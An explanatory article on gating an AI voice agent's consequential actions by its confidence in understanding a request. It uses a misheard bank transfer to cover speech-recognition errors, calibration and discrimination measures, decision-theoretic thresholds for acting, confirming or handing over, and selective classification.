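# Letting an AI agent act only when it is confident of what it was asked

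## How an agent can misunderstand a request, and what it can do about it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by calling software tools. A bank's agent might look up a balance, cancel a card or send a payment. To do what a customer wants, it first has to work out what the customer said and meant. Doubt about this is called *input uncertainty*. It differs from doubt about how to carry out the request. For example, an agent can be certain that a customer wants a refund but unsure which form to file.

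How much a misunderstanding matters depends on what the agent does as a result. A *consequential action* changes something outside the conversation and is hard or impossible to undo, such as sending money. Reading out a balance usually doesn't qualify. Designers can add a *gate*, a rule that decides before each consequential action whether the agent may take it. One proposal is to base this decision on how confident the agent is that it understood the request.

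### From a sentence to a transfer

Suppose a customer phones her bank's AI agent and says "Mere bhai ke account mein fifteen thousand transfer kar do", a mix of Hindi and English that means "Transfer fifteen thousand rupees to my brother's account". The line crackles at the end of "fifteen", and the agent hears "fifty". It picks the transfer tool, fills in the brother's account and 50,000, and sends the money unless something stops it. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake with a parcel for "fifteen Oak Street". An agent that places the order at once sends the parcel to number fifty. If it asks for the number first, it can get the address right, but the user has to answer another question.

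In practice, speech recognisers sometimes get amounts wrong. *SpeakPay* (2026) adapted Whisper, an openly available speech recogniser, to spoken payment requests in Nepali. The adapted model still got exactly one numeral wrong in 25 of 60 test utterances, most often by adding or dropping a zero, as when 5,000 became 50,000. It also put a 5 in front of some amounts, turning 800 into 5,800, probably because the Nepali words for "rupees" and "five" sound alike.

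Such errors are hard to spot later because the resulting tool call looks normal. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected requests that a model handled correctly as text but incorrectly as speech. In the largest group of failures, the model chose the right tool and the right fields but entered a wrong value. This group made up 57% of failures for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5.

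The standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes, the *word error rate*, is a poor guide to this danger. It counts the words that the transcript substitutes (S), deletes (D) or inserts (I), and divides by the number of words in the correct text:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

The recogniser got one of the ten words in the customer's sentence wrong, a word error rate of 10%, but that one word cost 35,000 rupees. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) therefore computes a second error rate for sums of money alone, which is 100% in this example. Word error rate can also overstate errors. If a recogniser writes "15,000" where the correct text has "fifteen thousand", it has heard the amount correctly, but a raw count records two errors. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that switches between digits and number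 words made up 16.1% of the English errors of GPT-Live, OpenAI's live voice model.

### Two designs, and what becomes of the doubt

In a *cascade*, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text, a language model reads the text and chooses an action, and a third component speaks the reply. A recogniser typically works with probabilities for competing words. In the bank's case, it might put 0.52 on "fifty" and 0.45 on "fifteen". The transcript contains only "fifty", without the probabilities, so the language model receives a near-even guess in the same form as a word that was certain.

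A cascade can keep this information. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how older dialogue systems used *confusion networks*, which carry the alternative hearings forward so that later stages can take them into account. A simpler method is to export the logarithm of the probability the recogniser gave each piece of text. A value of −0.65 corresponds to a probability of about 0.52. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Realtime transcription* guide shows developers how to request these values from one of its recognisers. The current version recommends a different model, gpt-live-transcribe, which returns no confidence scores. A bank that uses this model has to estimate doubt another way, for instance by running a second recogniser and checking whether the two agree.

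The alternative design gives the sound directly to a model that can process audio. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, write that this preserves details lost in transcription. In principle, such a model could take a crackle on the line into account when it fills in the amount. But as Xu and colleagues note, its intermediate decisions are harder to see, including any uncertainty about a word. The accompanying transcript doesn't solve this. According to OpenAI's *Realtime* reference, a separate recogniser produces the transcript, which may diverge from the model's interpretation and is only "a rough guide". A gate that relied on the transcript's confidence would measure the recogniser's uncertainty, while the agent acted on the audio model's interpretation, so the log could show fifteen thousand when the transfer was for fifty thousand.

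It is also unclear how much audio models use the sound itself. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared several audio models, example by example, with matching cascades, in which Whisper transcribes the speech and the same language model the audio model contains answers from the transcript. When the audio model Ultravox and its cascade both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. Billa could also read words of the transcript from Ultravox's internal states, and found that the model depended on this internal text to do its task. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, differed much more from its cascade, so the result doesn't hold for all audio models. The models tested are also at least a generation old.

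The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) found cascades consistently better than open audio models at calling tools, especially at filling in parameters. With newer models, Laskar and colleagues found a cascade 0.9 points ahead of direct audio for one model, and 0.4 and 1.5 points behind for two others. For a gate, the bigger difference between the two designs is where uncertainty can be detected.

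OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide also describes a mixed arrangement, in which a live voice model keeps up the conversation and delegates reasoning and tool use to a separate backend. OpenAI tells developers who run that backend themselves to prepare the requests it receives from transcripts and the application's own records. Doubt about what the user said can then disappear at that step, as it does in a cascade.

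### Where the doubt comes from

Noise, echo and gaps in the connection can blur or remove words. They can also lead a speech recogniser to add words. Ivry and colleagues cite tests in which recognisers given clipped recordings produced words that nobody had spoken.

Other requests are clearly audible, but the system was trained on too little speech of that kind. An *accent* is a way of pronouncing a language, typical of a region, a social group or speakers of another first language. A *dialect* also differs in vocabulary and grammar. *Code-mixing* is the use of two or more languages within one sentence or conversation. *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026), which treats code-mixing and code-switching as the same thing, cites a word error rate 30–50% higher than for ordinary speech (for example, 13–15% instead of 10%). The bank customer's "fifteen thousand" is an English phrase inside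 a Hindi sentence, and in *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026), a test of Hindi recognition, every system did worse on such words, by 2.6 to 15.6 points. *CoSE-E* (2026), which tests recognisers on code-switched business speech, found that when nobody specifies the language, Whisper picks one and translates the rest into English, so the agent may receive a fluent sentence that the caller never said.

Some input uncertainty would remain even with perfect speech recognition. If the customer has two brothers on her list of payees, "my brother's account" is ambiguous whether she says it or types it. When Laskar and colleagues made their test requests vaguer and gave them to models as text, one model's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 61.0% and another's from 62.2% to 37.6%. Switching the original requests from text to speech had lowered accuracy by between 1.8 and 4.8 points.

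An agent may also be unsure who is talking. For example, someone else in the room might say "fifty" and the agent might take it for the customer's correction. Xu and colleagues add that an agent has to work out whether it is being addressed, and that recognising a speaker does not show that they have the authority to make the request.

The customer may also not have finished speaking. If she says "fifty, sorry, fifteen", an agent that acts after the first word has heard her correctly but still sends the wrong amount. Some systems estimate the probability that a turn is over. The detector in OpenAI's *Realtime* reference gives a low probability when speech trails off into "uhhm", and waits longer. Uberti and Malkani note that guessing too soon cuts people off, while guessing too late makes the agent sluggish. Their newer system has no such detector in the audio path, but it still treats the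 latest message as provisional, because later speech can change its text and even which speaker it is attributed to. Xu and colleagues distinguish the moment when speech appears to end from the moment when the system lets its current interpretation govern an action. An agent can start preparing a transfer before the customer stops talking, as long as it can still discard that work.

A speech recogniser's confidence in its words covers only some of the ways an agent can misunderstand a request. Suppose the agent were 95% sure on each of five points: that the sound was clear enough, that it coped with the accent and language mix, that the request has one meaning, that the customer was the one speaking, and that she had finished. If the five were independent, the chance that all five hold would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. They are not independent, since a noisy room makes several of them worse at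 once, but the gap between 95% and 77% gives an idea of how much a score for the words alone can overstate the case for acting.

### The options

An agent that has formed a reading of a request has five courses open to it.

| Option | What the agent does | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Carries out its reading at once | Sends 50,000 rupees |
| Confirm | Repeats its reading and waits for a yes | Asks whether to send fifty thousand to the brother |
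| Clarify | Asks for the missing or doubtful part | Asks how much she wants to send |
| Hand over | Passes the request to a human | Puts her through to a clerk |
| Decline | Takes no action and explains that it won't | Leaves her to use the app or visit a branch |

To confirm a request, the agent tells the customer how it understood it, so the customer can catch any mistake. Clarification suits cases where the agent has no interpretation worth repeating. Every option below the first row takes the customer extra time, and some customers give up.

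Ivry and colleagues propose a scoring scheme for voice agents that counts a wrong order as a failure even if the agent later cancels and replaces it. Correctly guessing a missing house number also counts as a failure, because the task's rules require the agent to get the number from the user. The scheme counts extra conversational turns separately.

In its guide to prompting voice models, OpenAI advises developers to set the agent's behaviour by type of action. The agent can make a low-risk lookup as soon as the intent is clear and it has the required details. Before a payment or a cancellation, it should confirm the amount, the target and the consequence. For irreversible steps, it should also offer escalation where appropriate. If the audio is unclear, it should ask rather than guess or call tools. The guide also recommends reading identifiers such as account numbers back digit by digit,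 because errors can be missed when a number is read out whole. Reading the customer's amount back this way would also help, because "five, zero" sounds very different from "one, five".

### What a confidence score has to get right

*Confidence* is a number from 0 to 1 that a system assigns to its reading of a request. In a made-up batch of 100 calls, the bank's agent reports only two levels of confidence.

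| Confidence | Calls | Read correctly | Misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

*Calibration* is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If it were perfect, 95% of the readings at 0.95 would be right, and here 90% are. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, which *EpiCaR* (2026) writes as

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

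The formula sorts N readings into M bins by confidence. For each bin B, it takes the gap between the share of correct readings and the average confidence, multiplies it by the bin's share of all readings, and adds up the results. The bank's agent scores 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, where zero would be perfect.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right readings above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) counts a tie as half a win. The batch has 74 correct readings and 26 wrong ones, which makes 1,924 pairs. The correct reading has higher confidence in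 1,080 pairs and ties in 724, so AUROC is (1,080 + 362) / 1,924, or 0.75. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

If we add a gate with a *threshold* of 0.9, the agent acts without asking only when its confidence is at least 0.9. Its *coverage*, the share of requests on which it acts, is 60%. Its *selective risk*, the error rate among those requests, is 6 in 60, or 10%, compared with 26% if it acted on every request. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) also tracks the shares of errors that a gate catches and misses. Here the gate catches 20 of the 26 misreadings and misses six. It also stops 20 requests that the agent had read correctly.

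A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination, meaning it doesn't distinguish correct readings from incorrect ones. If an agent reads 30% of requests correctly and always reports a confidence of 0.30, its expected calibration error is zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, because every correct reading has the same score as every incorrect one. A threshold above 0.30 stops every request, while a threshold of 0.30 or below lets every request through, and 70% of the actions are wrong.

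An agent can also be poorly calibrated but rank its readings perfectly. Suppose the same agent reports 0.99 for each correct reading and 0.98 for each wrong one. Its expected calibration error is about 0.68 with bins a tenth wide, yet its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.985 perfectly separates the right readings from the wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* points out that rescaling scores without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged. Engineers with enough labelled examples can therefore often fix poor calibration afterwards, but doing so does not improve the ranking, which a gate depends on to let some requests through and stop others.

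### What should govern permission

One option is for the agent to act only when its confidence passes a threshold that depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys a broader move from using a model's uncertainty only to score finished output to using it to control what an agent does next, such as abstaining, diagnosing the source of its confusion or asking a question. The bank's agent would stop and ask if its confidence in "fifty" was 0.52, but would send the money if it was 0.97.

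Alternatively, the agent can decide whether to confirm a request based on the consequences of the action. Sending money is hard to reverse, so the agent confirms every transfer, however clear the line. This also catches requests that the agent misunderstood but was confident about, if the customer listens to the question. The drawback is that callers whom the agent understood perfectly have to answer the question too.

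The remaining option is to let the agent use its own judgement instead of a fixed rule. A capable model might consider that the line was bad, that fifty thousand is a large sum for this customer, and that she has sent her brother fifteen thousand every month this year, but it may not do so reliably.

The burdens an agent places on its users should also be shared fairly, and average figures can hide it when they are not. Suppose an agent reports a confidence of 0.8 on each of 100 calls and reads 80 of the requests correctly, so it is perfectly calibrated. Half of the callers speak the variety of Hindi it knows best, and it reads 45 of their 50 requests correctly. The other half mix in English, and it reads 35 of their 50 correctly. If it acts whenever its confidence is at least 0.8, it acts on all 100 requests, and the callers who mix languages suffer three times as many wrong transfers as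 the others.

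## The case for letting confidence decide

Every question takes up a caller's time, whether or not it catches a mistake, so it makes sense to ask only where mistakes are likely. In the made-up batch of 100 calls, confirming every request would take about four questions for each misreading caught. Confirming only those with confidence below 0.9 takes two. Questioning the other 60 callers as well would catch six more misreadings, one for every ten questions.

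Whether that drawback is worth accepting depends on what the agent is about to do. It probably is for a transfer of 50,000 rupees but not for a balance enquiry, so the transfer should have a higher threshold.

### The cost of acting and the cost of asking

Decision theory turns this argument into a rule. Let p be the chance that the agent's reading of the request is right, W the harm from a wrong action, and Q the burden of a question, including the caller's irritation. Asking doesn't always settle what the caller meant, so let r be the chance that the agent's reading is right after it asks.

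If the agent acts at once, its expected cost is (1 − p)W. If it asks, the question costs Q for certain, and a wrong action still follows with probability 1 − r, which makes Q + (1 − r)W. The agent should therefore act when

$$(1-p)W \le Q + (1-r)W$$

Dividing by W and rearranging gives the threshold:

$$p \ge r - \frac{Q}{W}$$

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so we can set Q to 1 and measure both in questions. Suppose the bank considers a wrong transfer as bad as 100 questions, and r is 0.98. The threshold is then 0.97, and asking has an expected cost of 3. If the agent hears "fifty" with a confidence of 0.52, acting has an expected cost of 48, so it should ask. At a confidence of 0.99, the expected cost of acting falls to 1, so it should send the money.

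| Cost of a wrong action, in questions | Threshold if r = 0.98 | Threshold if r = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.979 | 0.899 |

The threshold rises with the stakes, quickly at first and then hardly at all. It never exceeds r, however harmful the action, because an agent that is already surer than it would be after asking gains nothing from the question.

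The rule closely resembles one that engineers have long used in pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied systems that may reject an input, leaving it unclassified. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, Chow's model assigns a fixed loss to rejection, and the best classifier abstains when the expected loss from predicting is higher. If rejecting a request means asking a question that always succeeds, r is 1 and the threshold is 1 − Q/W, or 0.99 for the bank. The agent's rule differs only in that its loss from rejection includes the chance that the question fails. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule with the same error rate as Chow's rejects fewer inputs.

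### When asking doesn't help

Because r differs between callers, the rule can have the uncomfortable effect of producing more errors for callers the agent understands less well. Suppose the agent reads two customers' requests with a confidence of 0.93. The first customer speaks a variety of Hindi that the agent knows well, so r is 0.98 and the threshold is 0.97. The agent asks her to repeat the request, and 2% of such requests end in a wrong transfer. The second customer's repetitions often confuse the agent too, so r is 0.90 and the threshold is 0.89. The agent acts without asking, and 7% of such requests go wrong.

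The rule is right by its own standard not to ask the second customer, because asking would raise her error rate to 10%. But she gets fewer questions and more wrong transfers, so if the bank counted only questions, it would conclude that the agent served her better.

How far this goes depends on the kind of question. A fixed r suits an agent that asks the caller to say everything again and then discards its first reading. In a confirmation, the agent keeps the first reading unless the caller objects. Suppose callers always say yes to a right reading and correct a wrong one with probability c. Then r equals p + (1 − p)c, and the agent should act when

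$$p \ge 1 - \frac{Q}{cW}$$

With the bank's costs, the threshold is about 0.989 if callers correct 90% of misreadings and 0.98 if they correct half. At 0.93 confidence, the agent would now ask both customers a question, even the one whose corrections fail half the time. She would still suffer more wrong transfers than the other customer, 3.5% against 0.7%. How often real callers correct misreadings would have to be measured.

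Handing the request to a human adds a third option. Let H be its total cost, including the wait, the clerk's time and any mistakes the clerk makes. The agent should choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose H is 5, r is fixed, and asking means starting again. For the first customer, asking costs 3, so it is always better than a handover. For the second, asking costs 11, so a handover is better. The agent should then act only if its confidence is at least 1 − 5/100, or 0.95, so her request at 0.93 now goes to a clerk. If a long queue raises H to 20, asking costs less than a handover, and her threshold falls back to 0.89.

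In *Complementary computing*, Horvitz and Paek (2007) developed such a policy for VoiceDialer, a system that connected callers to Microsoft employees by name. In roughly 60,000 logged sessions, VoiceDialer succeeded 45% of the time, while 25% of callers asked for an operator and 13% hung up. Horvitz and Paek trained models to predict, at each step, how a call would end and how long it would take. Their policy transferred a caller once the expected time with the machine exceeded the expected time to get help from an operator. They simulated the policy on logged calls in which the caller had eventually asked for an operator. With no queue, it transferred all of these callers before they asked, and it transferred fewer as the assumed wait grew. The simulation considered only time, but they also described a fuller model that included staffing costs, callers' frustration and hang-ups.

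### Thresholds in spoken dialogue systems

Designers of interactive systems used this reasoning long before large language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Horvitz first derived a single probability threshold for choosing between acting and doing nothing. Adding the option to ask the user created a second threshold. LookOut did nothing if the probability was below the lower threshold, asked if it was between the two, and opened the calendar if it was above the upper one.

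Telephone systems typically used three confidence thresholds to choose among four actions. *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (Bohus, 2007) describes the scheme. The system accepts a value if its confidence is above the highest threshold. Below that, it confirms the value implicitly by mentioning it in the next question ("flying from Boston... where would you like to go?"). Below the second threshold, it confirms explicitly with a yes/no question, and below the third, it rejects what it heard. In one example policy, the system accepts above 0.8 and confirms implicitly between 0.44 and 0.8. The scheme is still in use. The documentation of Cognigy, a commercial platform for building conversational agents, describes a confidence threshold and a lower "reconfirmation threshold", between which the agent has to check its interpretation with the user.

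For a long time, these numbers were mostly guesses. According to Bohus, one commercial recogniser came with a rejection threshold of 45 out of 100 and a manual that strongly advised against changing it. Some designers assumed that a misunderstanding was twice as bad as a rejection. In *On the Utility of Decision-Theoretic Hidden Subdialog*, Paek and Horvitz (2003) criticised rules under which a system asks whenever its confidence is below n and it has asked no more than m times, because it is unclear how to choose n and m. In their own system, DeepListener, people used sliders to state how bad each outcome would be, and the program computed the best action. To show how stakes differ, they compared a misheard answer to "Would you like to view the next email message?" with a misheard answer to "Would you like a clean install?" of the operating system.

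DeepListener also let the penalty for a question grow with repetition, because people get more annoyed each time. If the penalty for asking the bank's customer a third question is 5 instead of 1, the threshold for acting drops from 0.97 to 0.93. A second hearing can also raise p, since the system combines it with the first.

*Making grounding decisions* (Skantze, 2007) used recorded conversations to estimate how many syllables a misunderstanding adds. It counted syllables because their total number was the best predictor of how satisfied users were. In the recordings, a Swedish system guided 16 people through a virtual city. If the system misheard a landmark, it might have to work out the user's position again, which took 97 syllables on average. A misheard destination added about 262 syllables, because the user could walk to the wrong place. With these figures, the system should accept "I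 can see a mailbox" without comment if the probability that it heard correctly is above about 0.83, but "I want to go to an ATM" only above about 0.96. It should never ask about the "two" in "a two storey building", because that detail narrows down the user's position too little to justify a question.

*A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) inferred how harmful different errors were from whether whole conversations succeeded. Bohus's thesis gives the details for RoomLine, a system for booking conference rooms. Using 449 sessions, he related success to how many pieces of information the system had picked up correctly and incorrectly at different points in the conversation. RoomLine had rejected everything with a confidence score below 0.3. From his analysis, Bohus recommended a threshold of 0.61 for specific questions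 such as the starting time, where a wrong value did the most damage, and no rejection for opening questions and yes/no questions. The model predicted that success would rise from 82.75% to 87.16%, but testing this would have required a new experiment.

Error weights learned in one system may not carry over to another. In *Modeling the cost of misunderstanding errors in the CMU Communicator dialog system*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2001) were surprised to find that false positives and false negatives traded off equally over a wide range, which doesn't fit the two-to-one rule of thumb.

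Recent work on language-model agents mostly replaces the confidence threshold with an estimate of the *value of information*, which is how much an answer is expected to improve the outcome. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea to statistical work of the 1950s and 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, call confidence thresholds brittle because each task needs its own tuning. Their agent weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, by up to 1.36 utility points when the penalty for asking was high. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar rule, under which the agent asks only if the value of asking, minus the penalty for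 asking, exceeds the value of acting now.

Unlike a simple gate, this approach has the agent ask a question only if the answer could change what it does. Suppose the agent can't tell whether the customer said "bhai" or "bhaiya", two Hindi words for a brother, and she has only one brother on her list of payees. Its confidence in the word may be low, but the transfer is the same either way. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a test of agents on this principle. Its agents plan with incomplete records, and a solver calculates the regret attached to each missing fact, so the value of a question doesn't depend on a human judge's opinion. For the bank's gate, p should therefore be the chance that the action is right, which can be higher than the chance that every word is right.

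### How people decide whether to ask

People face the same choice in conversation. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, tested whether people weigh uncertainty against cost. In the first experiment, 125 participants read scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. They chose between listing everything, listing only one category (such as soft drinks), and asking what the customer wanted. The researchers varied how predictable the customer's taste was and whether each category held two drinks or four.

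Participants with the longer list asked more often when they were unsure of the customer's taste. With the shorter list, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and unsure participants more often listed everything. So people preferred to ask when the safe option of listing everything took more work.

The second experiment, with 120 participants, concerned requests for action. In one scene, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Opening the wrong cabinet does little harm, but other scenes involved more serious mistakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take each action or to ask. A little uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points compared with none, and more uncertainty did not raise it further. Over the same two steps,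 the ratings for acting fell by about 26 points and then by another 8. Some of that fall may come from the design, since each cabinet had its own slider and a person who favoured one could rate the others low.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the results by *expected regret*, the average loss from acting now instead of with full information. For the bank this is (1 − p)W, the left-hand side of the rule. In their model, the probability of asking rises smoothly with regret:

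$$P(\text{ask}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau(\text{regret} - c)}}$$

The parameter c is the level of regret at which the probability of asking is one half, and it can be interpreted as the cost of a question. A larger τ makes the curve more like a gate with a sharp threshold. The model fitted the first experiment better than versions that left out either cost or uncertainty. It predicted how often people asked well, but was less accurate about which answer they gave when they did not ask.

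The second experiment supports the theory less clearly. The flat response to added uncertainty is compatible with a gate, because a random choice is right half the time with two cabinets and a third of the time with three, both far below the threshold for a serious mistake. The experiment would have needed cases with a probability of 0.8 or 0.95 to show where people stop asking. The effect of the stakes is more of a problem for the theory, because higher stakes raised the rating for asking by only 4.5 points. The theory also predicts that uncertainty should matter most when mistakes are serious, but a little uncertainty raised the rating by 21 points when they were serious and 19 points when they were minor. The participants behaved more like people who ask whenever they are in doubt. The experiments also never varied the burden of asking, so they provide little evidence about how people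 respond to Q.

### What the rule takes for granted

To use the rule, the bank has to measure the harm of a wrong transfer and the inconvenience of a question in the same unit. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that wasted time and a broken door have no obvious common unit. But a rough estimate of W may be enough. If r is fixed at 0.98, raising W from 50 to 1,000 moves the threshold only from 0.96 to 0.979. An error in r matters more because it shifts the threshold by the full amount of the error. W has a larger effect when the agent asks for confirmation. If callers correct 90% of misreadings, the same increase in W cuts the highest risk of a misreading that the agent should accept without asking from 2.2% to about 0.1%. Skantze notes that new thresholds would change the conversations used to estimate harm and inconvenience, so designers would have to keep redoing the estimates.

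The rule also treats the agent's confidence as a true probability. Skantze warns against using a recogniser's raw scores this way, although engineers can convert them into probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

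Calibration matters most around the threshold and above it. With a threshold of 0.97, it makes no difference whether a score of 0.30 really means 0.20 or 0.40, because the agent asks in either case. But suppose readings that score 0.98 are right only 90% of the time. The agent acts on them at an expected loss of 10 each, compared with 3 for asking. An average over all scores, such as the expected calibration error, can hide this overconfidence if few readings fall in that range.

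RoomLine shows how calibration can fail when the callers change. Its confidence model had learned from earlier calls, in which long utterances often came from people testing the system's limits and usually led to misunderstandings. It therefore gave long utterances low scores. In the later experiment, people had real tasks to complete, and their long answers to the opening question were generally in scope and correctly understood. RoomLine wrongly rejected 17.4% of utterances at that point, compared with about 2% elsewhere. The recommended threshold of zero compensated for this, but Bohus could find that threshold only because he had transcripts of what people had said.

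Finally, p has to cover what the customer wants as well as what she said. Horvitz's probability was about the user's goal. DeepListener estimated the speaker's intention separately from the command it had heard, which allowed for the possibility that it had overheard somebody else's conversation. If the bank's customer has two equally likely brothers on her list, the agent can be 99% sure of the words "my brother's account" and still have only about a 50% chance of paying the right one. With a threshold of 0.97, a gate that used the recogniser's score would let the transfer through, while one that used the probability of the whole interpretation would make the agent ask which brother she meant.

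## How selective classification sets the threshold

To use the cost rule, the bank needs a figure for the harm of a wrong transfer and a confidence score that is a true probability, and it may have neither. Selective classification starts instead from the share of wrong transfers the bank will accept, which may be easier to decide. The bank collects past requests whose correct reading it knows and looks for the lowest threshold that keeps the agent's errors within that limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, took this approach because costs are often hard to quantify, as when a self-driving system has to decide whether to hand control back to the driver.

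A threshold found this way depends on a score that ranks requests well. The score doesn't have to be a probability.

### Where the score comes from

The cheapest scores come straight from the probabilities that a model gives to competing readings. In the customer's call, the recogniser put 0.52 on "fifty" and 0.45 on "fifteen", and we can put the remaining 0.03 on "sixty". The *top probability* is 0.52. The *margin*, which is the lead of the best reading over the second best, is 0.07. *Entropy* measures how widely the probability is spread:

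$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It comes to 1.16 bits for this call. With probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, it would be 0.22 bits.

These scores can rank requests differently. Suppose the most likely reading of each of two requests has a probability of 0.50. The first request has one other reading, at 0.50, and the second has fifty, at 0.01 each. The second request looks safer by margin (0.49 against 0) but far more doubtful by entropy (3.8 bits against 1).

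A tool call is a string of *tokens*, the pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. Multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the probability of the whole call, so a call of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of about 0.82.

Other scores take extra computation. The agent can produce the call several times, with some randomness, and check how often the versions agree. *Semantic entropy* measures this agreement by grouping versions with the same meaning and computing the entropy over the groups. The agent can also state its confidence in words, such as "90% sure". In a related method called P(True), the model sees its own call and judges whether it is correct.

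| Score | What it needs | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability, margin, entropy | The model's probabilities | Almost nothing |
| Agreement among samples | Only the model's output | Several extra runs, often five or ten |
| Confidence stated in words | Only the model's output | A few extra words or one extra run |
| Separately trained error predictor | Labelled past requests, and sometimes the model's internal states | Little, once trained |

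Extra runs don't always give a better score. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested how well different scores separate correct tool calls from incorrect ones, using eight language models with up to 12 billion parameters. The probability of the whole call reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for semantic entropy with ten samples, 0.68 for P(True) and 0.61 for the length of the call alone.

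Sampling helped so little because the models gave almost every token a very high probability. The average was 0.97, against 0.71 when the same models answered ordinary questions. In one example, a model wrongly added the argument "year=1882" to a call. The token probability dipped slightly there, which lowered the probability of the whole call, but every sample repeated the mistake. With 30 samples, or with more randomness, semantic entropy caught up on requests that the tools could serve, but it took many times the computation.

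Many errors remain with an AUROC in this range. Ye and colleagues found that, for requests that needed several calls and a choice of functions, setting aside the least certain 30% raised accuracy from 79% to 86%, so about one in seven of the remaining requests still went wrong.

These requests were also typed. In a cascade, where a speech recogniser passes a transcript to the model, the probability of the call doesn't include the recogniser's uncertainty about the transcript, so a gate for spoken requests has to account for both.

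An error predictor can learn from signs that the final probabilities don't show. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor called MICE that examines the model's internal states before the agent runs a tool call. A language model computes its output in a stack of layers (32 in Llama3-8B, one of the models used in the paper). MICE turns the state of each intermediate layer into text, as if the model had stopped there. When a user asked about the chance of rain in Sydney, the text from layer 5 was gibberish, layer 25 produced scattered words from the question, and layer 31 produced a garbled version of the weather call that came out of layer 32.

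MICE then measures how similar each layer's text is to the final call. It feeds these similarities and the call's probability to a classifier trained on 1,500 labelled calls to estimate the chance that a call is correct. The hypothesis is that a call is more likely to be correct if it formed gradually across the layers than if it changed near the end. MICE needs access to the model's internal states, so the bank couldn't use it with a closed model from an outside supplier.

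It also needs labelled mistakes to learn from. *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the model's internal state to estimate how unsure the model is and whether any available tool fits the request. A model can be fairly sure of a call that makes no sense. Asked for the area of a triangle, Gemma-3-4B called a body-mass-index calculator and entered the triangle's height as a person's height. At a setting that blocked 5% of needed calls, T-Lens stopped 52% of the calls for which no tool was suitable. Entropy alone stopped 35%, and a predictor trained on labelled calls stopped 56%. T-Lens doesn't check the values in a call, so it probably wouldn't catch a transfer of 50,000 rupees that should have been 15,000.

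### The risk-coverage curve

We can see how useful a score is for a gate by sorting requests by confidence and lowering the threshold one request at a time. Here are ten made-up requests to the bank's agent.

| Confidence | Reading | Coverage with the threshold here | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.98 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.96 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.93 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
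| 0.90 | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.84 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.75 | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.66 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.52 | Wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 0.41 | Right | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the *risk-coverage curve*. The error rate is zero while the agent acts on up to 30% of requests, then jumps to 25%, falls to 14% at 70% coverage, and rises to about 30%. A single confident mistake causes the jump, so a bank that raised its threshold from 0.75 to 0.93 would ask more questions and also have a higher error rate among its transfers.

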